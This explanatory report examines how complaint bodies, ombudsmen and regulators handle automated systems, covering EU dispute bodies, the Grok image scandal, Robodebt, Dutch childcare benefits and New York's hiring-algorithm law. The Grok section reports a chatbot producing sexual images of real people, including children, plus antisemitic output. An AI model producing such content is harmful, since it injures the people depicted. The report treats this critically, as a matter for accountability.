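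Neither percentage shows how many users got their post or account back, because Appeals Centre Europe does not receive consistent information on what platforms do with its decisions. It can report individual successes. In December 2025, a Czech photographer complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, although the picture was blurred as Meta's rules require. Meta restored it in March 2026. TikTok reported that it had carried out a decision in favour of a Romanian user whose account it had suspended for hate speech.

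User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, has better data because it routinely asks platforms what they did. According to Eder and colleagues, platforms ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in 64.9% of cases. This rate includes cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so the platform had nothing to change. It approached 90% at TikTok and was about 13% for Meta's platforms. Users got the result they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta's platforms.

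Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and the other contributors work for Tremau, which sells content moderation software, so all of them stand to benefit if the system grows. Their interest does not explain such a wide gap between companies that User Rights measured in the same way. The article also reports that 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases ended early because the platform reversed its decision after learning of the dispute, although at one platform only about 2% did. Filing a dispute can help a user even where the platform would probably ignore a ruling.

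Article 24 requires platforms to publish the share of out-of-court decisions they have carried out. A dispute body could compare those reports with its own records, and Eder and colleagues note that any discrepancies could interest regulators.

### Grok's images of real people

In August 2025, Grok's maker, xAI, released an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode for sexual content. That month the Consumer Federation of America and other US consumer groups asked the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to investigate the tool, because they feared it would produce sexual images of real people without their consent. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the European Commission had already raised concerns about Grok that summer after the chatbot produced antisemitic content, including praise for Hitler.

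From late December 2025, X users posted photographs of real people and asked Grok to undress them. This took only a picture and a few words, and some of the people pictured were children (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*). Women whose photographs had been altered protested publicly, and news organisations covered the story in the first days of January. On 2 January French ministers reported the images to prosecutors and to Arcom, France's Digital Services Coordinator.

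EDRi wrote that Grok produced more than 3 million sexual images of women and minors in 11 days, and Vergnolle wrote that it produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Both figures are estimates that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made from a sample of Grok's output, so they are less certain than "more than" and "at least" suggest. Even if the true number were half the larger estimate, Grok would have produced about 1.5 million such images in 11 days.

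On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot on 10 and 11 January. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on 14 January. On 9 January X restricted image generation on the network to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

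The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January, after X had announced these changes. Under the DSA, very large platforms have to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal content. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation covers whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the network. It also covers whether X sent the Commission a special risk assessment before releasing them, as the DSA requires for changes with a critical impact on a platform's risks. The Commission also widened an older inquiry into how X recommends posts. It may impose measures if X makes no significant changes, or accept commitments from the company, according to Bellissens's *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA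 compliance* (2026).

More than ten months later, the Commission had still not reached a decision. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December 2026, treated the investigation as pending and found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argued that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission agrees, other platforms will find it harder to leave a built-in chatbot out of their reports.

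X has faced other DSA cases, but they did not settle this one. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the European Commission approved X's plan for complying with the DSA in July 2026. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* covers the US government's support for Musk, X's owner, in contesting a fine for breaking transparency rules.

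The consumer groups gave the earliest of these warnings about the "spicy" mode, in a letter to American officials who had no duty to answer it. When the images spread, the women affected, journalists and campaigners raised the alarm, mostly in public. The European Commission did not credit user complaints in its announcement. The first action in the EU came about five months after the consumer groups' letter and about two weeks after the surge in late December. EDRi welcomed the formal proceedings but called them late.

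The complaint chain was badly suited to the problem. Users could send X notices about images, but had to link to each image separately, and anyone could make another in seconds. Appeals Centre Europe does not cover X, and it does not accept disputes about child sexual abuse material on the platforms it does cover. A complaint to a Digital Services Coordinator could have challenged the feature itself, but only after people had seen what it did.

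Under the DSA, only X could have given an earlier warning, by assessing the feature before releasing it. Outsiders could not have done this because they did not know how the company had prepared. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post account of internal documents, which suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect under the AI Act in the first week of December 2026. The Act has its own complaint tool, set out in SpringLex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will achieve more than strictly enforcing the old ones.

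### Can disputes about single posts reveal a faulty system?

Hughes (2026) argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that the dispute bodies' decisions, taken together, reveal recurring problems in how platforms moderate content. He is chief executive of one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, so he has an interest in showing that its work matters. Eder and colleagues add that a platform could use well-reasoned decisions to rewrite unclear rules, retrain moderators and adjust the thresholds at which its software acts.

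The main evidence comes from three groups that campaign against hate speech. They sent Appeals Centre Europe posts that platforms had refused to remove. The centre's staff reviewed more than 1,000 of these cases, and the centre disagreed with the platform in 68% of them. The rate was 84% for digiQ, a Slovak association whose disputes mostly concerned posts in Slovak. The centre reported that these posts had either escaped the platforms' automated filters or not been assessed at all. This could well be a systemic fault, since software trained mainly on widely spoken languages may miss abuse in smaller ones.

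But the groups chose to dispute posts they thought broke the rules, so the 84% does not measure how much Slovak hate speech platforms miss. The rate for "NEVER AGAIN", a Polish group, was 64%, but this does not prove that platforms moderate Polish better, because the group may have sent harder cases. Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Among reviewed posts that users had reported as hate speech, the centre disagreed with TikTok 83% of the time and with YouTube 58%, but the mix of posts may have differed. A random sample of rejected reports in each language would be a much better test.

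Outsiders cannot easily draw such a sample. Platforms must send their statements of reasons to a public database run by the European Commission, but they only have to give reasons when they restrict a post or account. The database therefore has no record of decisions to leave a reported post up. This makes the campaign groups' disputes useful, even though they are a skewed sample.

The three groups' cases also seem to have confirmed suspicions more than they uncovered anything new. Hughes says the groups had already raised these patterns with the platforms. The cases gave them an independent ruling on each post, which is harder for a company to dismiss than a campaigner's opinion. In March 2026 the European Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators, invited the centre to contribute to a report on systemic risks, and it sent them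 the cases. The centre knew of only a handful of these rulings that platforms had carried out, but regulators can still learn from disputes that platforms ignore.

Appeals Centre Europe began taking disputes about fraud in December 2025. By March 2026 it had reviewed 45 suspected scams that platforms had left online, and it disagreed with the platform on 36 of them (80%). On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) described a much larger failure on Facebook and Instagram, where millions of scam advertisements had been shown billions of times in the EU. Some used AI to impersonate public figures and fake their recommendation of an investment. The Commission also objected that Meta gave users poor tools for reporting the advertisements.

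The two findings agree, but the disputes did not prompt the investigation, which began in April 2024, well over a year before the centre accepted its first fraud case. The Commission could also examine Meta's own risk assessments, and found that the danger had hardly changed over four annual reports. A dispute body judging an advertisement cannot learn from it how many similar ones the company accepted or what its managers knew.

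A dispute about an AI-made video shows the same limit. In March 2026 International Media Support, a media charity, complained about a TikTok news report on Russian missiles that gave a real newsreader a false voice and matching lip movements. Appeals Centre Europe found that the clip broke TikTok's rules on AI-generated content. It was still online in mid-April. The charity had noticed many similar videos about the war and suspected a broader pattern, but the ruling covered only the one clip because the centre does not comment on general policy in its decisions.

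Default decisions may be the strongest sign of a system-wide fault. In thousands of cases a platform had closed an account and then did not produce the post that supposedly justified it. This evidence does not depend on a campaign group's choice of examples, and the failures affect the basic promise that users can contest a suspension. The centre cannot tell whether the platforms lost track of the posts or chose not to send them. Eder and colleagues point to the first explanation for some companies, whose internal systems make past decisions hard to trace. Similarly, where User Rights expected a platform to supply restricted content, it decided 66% of cases without the information it needed. Platforms, dispute bodies and regulators are now negotiating standards for sharing evidence.

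The outside bodies would struggle if many more users came to them. Eligible disputes at Appeals Centre Europe grew ninefold between April 2025 and March 2026, and it wants platforms to tell users about the service more clearly, which would increase the number further. Platforms rejected about 27.6 million internal appeals in the second half of 2025. If 1% of those appeals had gone to an outside body, the bodies would have received 276,000 disputes, about 35 times as many as they decided in that period. They could review a sample of those disputes to look for patterns, but each user would want a ruling on their own account.

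## The Australian ombudsman and automated welfare debts

Unlike the dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act, an ombudsman can demand an agency's files and examine a whole system. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal government bodies, has done this with two automated welfare systems. In 2017 the office examined the debt scheme later known as Robodebt and failed to recognise that it was unlawful. In 2025 it found that another system had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people.

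### What an ombudsman can do

Under Australia's Ombudsman Act 1976, anyone can complain free of charge about how a federal agency has treated them. The ombudsman's staff may investigate the complaint or decline it, and the office can also investigate without a complaint. Staff usually begin by asking the agency for information. If that fails, the ombudsman can issue a formal notice requiring officials to hand over documents and answer questions. An agency cannot withhold a document on the ground that it contains the agency's legal advice.

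If an agency has acted unlawfully, unfairly or unreasonably, the ombudsman can recommend a remedy and publish a report. If the agency does nothing, the ombudsman can take the matter to the prime minister and Parliament, but only a court or tribunal can set a decision aside. An ombudsman can also criticise conduct that is lawful but unfair, which judges mostly cannot do. A department can quote a favourable report to its critics.

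### How averaging created debts

Centrelink, the welfare service of the Department of Human Services (DHS), worked out unemployment benefits from what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office normally held only a total for the year. DHS had long compared the two sets of records. According to the acting ombudsman's report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), this produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, but staff could investigate only the 20,000 or so with the highest risk. In those cases, they asked the person for payslips and, if necessary, used the department's legal powers to get pay records from the employer.

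Robodebt removed most of this work. From July 2015 staff stopped contacting employers. If a person did not supply fortnightly income figures, staff spread the tax office's total evenly over the period of employment. An online system started doing the same in July 2016 with about 1,000 cases and launched fully in September. DHS expected to carry out 783,000 checks in the 2016–17 financial year, about 39 times the old number.

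Suppose a casual worker has the same employer all year. She earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights (all sums are in Australian dollars). In the other 13 she has no shifts and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above $100 that she earns in a fortnight. She earns nothing while claiming, so she is entitled to the full $500 each time. Averaging spreads her $26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, as if she had earned $1,000 in each.

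| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights with work | 13 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit allowed after averaging | No claim | $50 |
| Supposed overpayment | $0 | $450 |

The system would bill her $5,850 (13 times $450) and could add a 10% recovery fee of $585, although she owes nothing. The result would be right for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight. Averaging could understate the debt of someone who claimed benefits while working and hid the income.

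The system applied a fixed rule, without machine learning, and staff had already applied that rule by hand for a year. The harm came from using the rule before anyone had looked for actual pay records, and from leaving people to find those records themselves. Some people had to account for jobs they had done six years earlier, for employers that had since closed. Missing evidence counted against the person, the opposite of the rule for US credit bureaus.

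### What people complained about

The ombudsman's office received 241 complaints about the online system between November 2016 and January 2017, and others had arrived in the two months before. Contacts about Centrelink as a whole rose from 835 in July 2016 to 1,563 in January 2017. DHS reported that it had received fewer than one complaint for every 100 letters it sent. This was probably an undercount, because DHS did not record requests for reassessment as complaints. A woman whom Glenn calls Ms C emailed a minister to say that she had lost a job because of the stress and was having suicidal thoughts, but her email does not appear to have been counted as a complaint.

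Several people had identified the central fault. Ms D, who had worked casually for three employers, objected that DHS had averaged her income over 26 fortnights. Mr S, a security guard, said he claimed benefits only when he had no work. Averaging gave him a debt of $3,777.43, which fell to zero on reassessment. Ms H received a demand for $5,874.53 because tax records showed her working for one business all year. She had left in November 2010, and Centrelink had confirmed this with the employer the next month. Centrelink still sent her case to a debt collector before anyone checked the file.

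Seven of the debts Glenn describes totalled $20,689 and fell to $1,717 after staff reviewed them. He chose these cases to illustrate problems, so the 92% reduction is weak evidence about debts in general. But it shows that Centrelink could reach very different answers once it had better information.

### What the 2017 report found and missed

According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017), the investigation began in January 2017 and the report came out on 10 April. That was only about seven months after the debt system's full launch.

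Glenn treated the objections to averaging mainly as a communication problem. DHS's letters had left out the helpline number and had not explained averaging, and its staff had too little training to help. He thought it unreasonable to expect people to find old records that the department had the power to obtain. His eight recommendations included explaining averaging in the letters, using DHS's powers when people could not get evidence, and evaluating the system before expanding it. Partly in response to his office, DHS had already given people 28 days to reply instead of 21, made it easier to use bank statements as evidence, and stopped automatically adding the recovery fee for people who gave a reason for their mistakes. These changes would have helped some people get rid of false debts.

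The report was much too generous about the accuracy of the debts. Glenn was satisfied that they were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time", but any correctly calculated debt meets that standard, however poor the information. He also rejected press reports of a 20% error rate. That figure was the share of people who turned out to owe nothing after DHS contacted them, and it had been about the same under the manual process. But it could not include people who never replied or who gave up looking for payslips, and their debts were the most likely to be based on averages. DHS had never estimated how many debts were too high. The ombudsman suggested that DHS test a large sample, but did not test one himself.

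Glenn also did not ask whether the law allowed DHS to base a debt on an average. His report explains that a person's entitlement depends on income in each fortnight. It also quotes a DHS guideline that allowed averaging only after staff had tried "every possible means" of finding the real figures, and that required evidence of a legally recoverable debt. Glenn did raise a legal doubt about the automatic recovery fee, but left it for the courts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* shows that the office understood how much had changed, as it described a shift in the quality of information DHS was prepared to base a decision on.

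DHS accepted all eight recommendations. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" in carrying them out, while Centrelink was still raising debts from averages. Officials and ministers had meanwhile cited the 2017 report to defend the scheme.

### What the departments withheld

In July 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, found that DHS and the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had misled the ombudsman's office about Robodebt. Lawyers at Social Services had advised in late 2014 that the proposed use of averaging did not fit the law. The departments kept this advice from the ombudsman's investigators and relied on a January 2017 opinion that accepted averaging as a last resort. Evidence to the commission also showed that DHS had suggested wording for the ombudsman's report and that the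 office had adopted some of it.

The ombudsman's office still had a clue, because Glenn cites a February 2015 minute from DHS to the social services minister, which mentioned advice that the scheme would need a change in the law. The office could have used a formal notice to obtain that advice.

Others had already answered the legal question. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish such rulings, and DHS neither appealed nor changed the scheme, so the ruling helped only the person who brought the case. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, but the department never asked for a final version.

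A lawsuit ended the scheme. Deanna Amato, represented by Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. On 19 November 2019, 31 months after the ombudsman's report, the government said it would stop raising debts from averages alone. Eight days later it conceded in court that Amato's debt was invalid, and in May 2020 it promised refunds.

The Federal Court approved a class action settlement in June 2021. The government had unlawfully claimed about $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and about 381,000 of them had paid $751 million. It refunded that money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid $112 million in compensation. Evidence from the Royal Commission then led the claimants to challenge the settlement as too low. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million, subject to the court's approval.

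### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, reached the right conclusion in 2017, but the government took years to act on it. His August report concerned 232 families whose childcare benefit the tax authority had stopped in 2014 because it suspected their childcare agency of fraud. The authority cut off the money before establishing whether the individual parents had done anything wrong, then left many of their objections undecided for years. Van Zutphen recommended an apology and compensation. A lawyer at the tax authority had also advised compensation in March 2017, in a memo that became public only in 2020.

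The government waited until November 2019, when an advisory committee also recommended compensation. By then journalists and members of parliament had shown that the problem affected far more than the 232 families. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned in January 2021, 41 months after the ombudsman's report.

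The tax authority had also used a self-learning model to select benefit applications for checking. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Van Zutphen had investigated how officials treated the families but not how the software chose whom to check. Parents could complain about losing the benefit but had no way of knowing why the model had selected their application.

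### Automatic cancellations in Australia

The second Australian case concerned a one-word change to a statute. People on unemployment benefits have to apply for jobs and attend appointments. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, those who repeatedly fail to do so without a good reason can lose a week's payment, then two weeks', and finally have their benefit cancelled, which means losing at least four weeks' income. Until April 2022, the law required officials to impose the penalty if they found persistent failures and no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials had to consider whether the penalty suited the person's circumstances. But the computer system kept cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded a failure without an excuse.

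According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) thought the amendment only described existing practice and therefore made no changes. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the software worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the new wording. Services Australia, the renamed DHS, asked about the switch from "must" to "may" while the bill was in draft, but raised no further concerns once DEWR replied that its processes would stay the same. Software tests compared the system with the departments' own business rules, so they could not catch a rule that was inconsistent with the law.

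Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask for advice on it and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024 without announcing it, and told the ombudsman's office on 27 November. In early December the Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare group, separately complained about unlawful cancellations. ACOSS (2025) also objected to the scale of the system, which had suspended payments a million times in a year.

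The ombudsman, Iain Anderson, opened an own-motion investigation on 4 February 2025. Anderson (2025) later announced a wider scope in *Public Statement Targeted Compliance Framework Investigation* but gave no details, because the office investigates in private. The first report, in August, concluded that the cancellations were unlawful. It also listed five software errors, one of which was caused by the repairs to two earlier ones. The consultancy Deloitte had reported in June, after a review, that it could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions.

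The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) counted 985 unlawful decisions affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of people using the employment service. By 1 December, 604 people had received $872,964, or about $1,445 each. The ombudsman still judged the compensation process unfair. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations offered money only to people it thought would have kept their payments if officials had applied the law properly. Anyone who had lost more, for example by having to borrow money, had to claim separately, in some cases more than three years after the event.

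The departments did not dispute the findings. DEWR accepted every recommendation in the first report (DEWR, *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report*, 2025), and Services Australia accepted the five that concerned it. DEWR also accepted the recommendations addressed to it in the second report (DEWR, *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report*, 2025).

### Had anything improved?

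In 2025 the ombudsman's office compared what the software did with the words of the statute, which it had not done in 2017, and stated plainly that the departments had acted unlawfully. DEWR paused the cancellations about four months after receiving a draft legal opinion, whereas Social Services had let 15 months pass between the Clayton Utz draft and the end of averaging.

The error went unnoticed for 17 months, until lawyers found it by chance, and the ombudsman learned of it only after DEWR had known for more than a year. The people affected could not easily have reported it, because they could see that their payments had stopped but not that no official had considered whether to impose the penalty. Welfare groups had warned Parliament about automated penalties before the 2022 law passed, and Parliament responded by requiring DEWR to adopt a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards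 for people who use its online services. DEWR was still considering comments on a draft in late 2026, more than four years later.

DEWR has begun to restore the penalties. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, its head, Duggan (2026), promised that each power would return only once its processes and software complied with the law. Two powers resumed on 26 October 2026, including the power to cancel payments when people do not re-engage with employment services within four weeks. The cancellations that the ombudsman found unlawful remain on hold until early 2027. The government has promised human involvement in key decisions.

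In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) and four other groups objected that DEWR had left their questions unanswered. In a single year before the pause, officials and software cancelled more than 80,000 payments under the rules that have since resumed. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that the centre published a guide to help people check what they are told about their obligations. Most of the evidence that the new checks work comes from DEWR itself, though its promise may prove sound.

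### What an ombudsman needs to test an automated system

An ombudsman has to see the rules that the software applies, but seeing them is not enough to show whether a system is lawful. Glenn examined Robodebt's business rules and found that they captured the law accurately. The flaw was using average income in place of the fortnightly income that the law required. To find it, someone had to check which section of the law allowed each step, and for that the ombudsman needed independent lawyers as well as the departments' own advice.

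A random sample of decisions would also have helped, because complaints come only from people who notice a problem and have the energy to pursue it. In 2017 the office could have drawn a few hundred debts, including some from people who never replied, and used DHS's powers to obtain the real pay records to see how often averaging went wrong. This would have taken staff and money, but very little compared with the cost of the refunds.

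Following the Royal Commission's recommendations, Parliament gave agency heads a duty to help the ombudsman's investigations and gave the office stronger access to agencies' records. Parliament of Australia's *Annual reports of agencies* mentions the office's work to adopt these powers. Before these changes, the ombudsman could already recommend that an agency ask the administrative tribunal for an advisory opinion on a legal question. Such an opinion might have settled the dispute over averaging in 2017.

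The Commonwealth Ombudsman still depends on agencies to report their own errors promptly, and after DEWR's delay it could only urge them to do so. It also cannot suspend a system while it investigates, so a department that disagrees can keep using the system until a court stops it.

Machine learning would make testing harder. An investigator can read a rule that divides income by 26 and compare it with a statute. A model like the Dutch one has no rule to read, so investigators would need its training data, its results for different groups of people, and staff who know how to test it. They may be able to get the data through a power to demand documents, but they would have to find the expertise another way.

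Large numbers of complaints are less of a problem for investigations of whole systems, because one finding can lead to a remedy for people who never complained. The 241 complaints recorded in three months were enough to prompt an inquiry into a system that was sending hundreds of thousands of letters. But an office still has to read the complaints it receives, and AI-written complaints are adding to the caseloads of British ombudsmen, which may leave their staff less time for such investigations.

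## Complaints under New York City's hiring algorithm law

New York City chose to enforce Local Law 144, a 2021 law on software that scores or ranks job applicants, mainly by answering complaints. It received about two in the first two years. By comparison, the Commonwealth Ombudsman had 241 complaints from three months to draw on when it examined Robodebt. New York's problem is too few complaints, while some other offices are burdened by AI-written ones.

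### What the law requires

Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. According to DCWP's official guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to classify candidates or predict how well they will do. It applies to jobs based at an office in the city, including remote jobs attached to one. It does not cover software that only searches for people to invite to apply.

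The software must also "substantially assist" or replace human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three ways this can happen: the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. The law therefore does not cover an employer that gives a score and an interview equal weight. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, notes that one employer may need an audit while another using the same software does not. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

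The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by that of the group selected most often. The result is the *impact ratio*. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. As a rule of thumb, US employment regulators suspect discrimination when the ratio is below 0.8.

The employer must publish a summary of the audit, but the law sets no passing score. Under DCWP's guidance, an employer can keep using a tool whatever the audit finds, as long as it obeys other discrimination laws. By contrast, when the city council approved the bill, O'Brien (2021), in *A new bill would limit employers’ use of A.I. hiring tools*, described it as banning tools unless a yearly audit showed that they would not discriminate.

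At least 10 business days before using such a tool, employers must also tell candidates who live in the city that they will use it and which qualifications or characteristics it assesses. They can do this in the job advertisement, by letter or by email, but a general statement on their careers page is enough.

The employment law firm Fisher Phillips lists penalties of $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, with each day counted as a separate violation. At the top rate, a violation that lasted a year would cost $547,500.

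### Why the city waited for complaints

People can complain through DCWP's website or by calling 311, the city's general hotline. DCWP asks them to describe the job, name the tool and its type, report any notice they received, and explain the suspected violation. Discrimination claims go to another agency, the Commission on Human Rights. DCWP's guidance mentions no deadline for handling a complaint and no right to a reply.

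In June 2025, DCWP's commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described an "education-first approach" to employers and workers.

According to *Null Compliance*, DCWP relied on complaints because the law gave it no power to investigate proactively. State auditors later concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement, but that DCWP rarely used it.

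NHTSA, the road safety agency, also relies on complaints, but it can compare them with the crash reports companies have to send it. DCWP has no equivalent, because employers post their audits on their own websites rather than sending them to the city.

### The Comptroller's audit

Those auditors work for the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, whose office checks how public agencies perform. In a December 2025 report covering July 2023 to June 2025, they called DCWP's enforcement "ineffective".

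RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance website's summary of the audit, reports two complaints. This is a weak source, but stronger ones also report hardly any. Employment lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) write of "very few" complaints in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*. DCWP said in September 2024 that it had received none, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). If all these accounts are right, both complaints came after the law had been in force for more than a year.

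The auditors tested the hotline by posing as complainants, and only three of their 12 calls reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. DCWP's records also lacked details of what complaints were about and how staff had resolved them.

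Bad routing cannot fully explain the low number. If the hotline lost three-quarters of all complaints, the two that got through would imply about eight attempts in two years. The estimate is rough, since it relies on only 12 calls and people could also complain online, but eight would still be very few for a city with millions of workers.

The auditors then rechecked 32 companies whose published bias audits DCWP had reviewed. DCWP had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who conducted them, the data they used and how employers published the results. DCWP's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. DCWP had picked the 32 companies from lists of those that had published an audit, so the review missed employers that had ignored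 the law altogether.

### The city's response and changes in 2026

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and cited limited resources as its reason for relying on complaints. It accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to give complainants clearer instructions, improve training and record-keeping, and get help from the technology office when reviewing audits. It would not study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the possible violations the auditors had found.

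In January 2026, shortly after DCWP gave this response, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, put Sam Levine in charge of the agency. Levine had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. In October Levine spoke at a city council hearing on AI. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes the administration's strategy as enforcing existing laws and strengthening the city's ability to challenge technology companies.

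DCWP's more aggressive enforcement under Levine has yet to visibly extend to Local Law 144. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), a review of the agency's first months under Levine, covers cases about hidden fees, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay, but none about hiring software. No penalty under Local Law 144 seems to have become public since. In August, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the web page where people can find out how to complain, still stated that the agency "will begin enforcement" on 5 July 2023.

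### How many employers posted audits

*Null Compliance* offers the best independent evidence on how employers responded to the law. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list of 511, mostly large internship providers and companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for each employer's bias audit and notice as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on its website and LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

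| Employers | Number | Posted a bias audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without job openings in the city at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The 5% is not a compliance rate, because an employer with no audit on its website may use no such software, may think the law doesn't cover its software, or may be breaking the law, and outsiders cannot tell which. The researchers called this situation "null compliance". The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. The sample also leaned towards professional jobs, and employers in other sectors may behave differently.

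The number of published audits grew slowly. Columbia News Service reported that a crowd-sourced tracker listed 25 companies in September 2024, two of which had since taken their audits down.

### Why people harmed by hidden decisions do not complain

An applicant who receives a rejection usually has no way of knowing whether a person or a program made the decision. The notice should solve this, but employers provide it only if they decide that the law applies to them. Applicants are least able to report the use of a tool without notice, because the notice would have told them about the tool. They would also struggle to name the tool, as DCWP asks them to. Applicants may not find a notice even when it is published. The students often failed to find one after clicking through 17 pages on average, and mistook privacy statements and diversity reports for the documents they were looking for.

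Applicants also cannot see how the software treated everyone else. Suppose the tool that advances 40% of men and 30% of women assesses 100 applicants of each sex, all equally qualified. It rejects 70 women, but would have rejected only 60 at the men's rate. Ten women therefore lost out because of the bias, and they get the same email as the other 60. Even a woman who knew these figures could conclude only that she had a one in seven chance of being one of the ten. Bias in hiring shows up only when someone compares many decisions, whereas owners of Teslas that ran red lights could see the fault themselves.

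The few applicants who suspect something have little to gain from complaining. DCWP can fine the employer, but Local Law 144 does not entitle the applicant to compensation or a new decision, and *Null Compliance* notes that it gives job seekers no right to sue. An employer that audited a biased tool and published the result has not broken this law. Applicants may also be reluctant to complain about a company if they want to apply there again.

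In February 2026 DCWP publicised a different kind of case involving job seekers, against employment agencies that had charged illegal placement fees. It won a judgment against one agency for more than $2.2 million in penalties and nearly $1 million in restitution. People who pay a fee know they have paid it and can get it back.

### Could few complaints mean little harm?

DCWP's view that most employers comply may be right. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and one company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. The published audits also look good, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8.

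But employers choose which audits the public sees. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8 for some group. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who might sue it for discrimination, and its lawyers may consider a city fine the smaller risk. One employer in the researchers' records took down a report with ratios below 0.8.

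A good ratio does not prove that a tool is fair either. A Stanford study, reported in Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026), found that tools can pass a bias audit and still discriminate by race in particular roles. This can happen under New York's rules because an audit may combine data from several employers hiring for different positions. A tool that favours white applicants for one job and black applicants for another could look fair on average.

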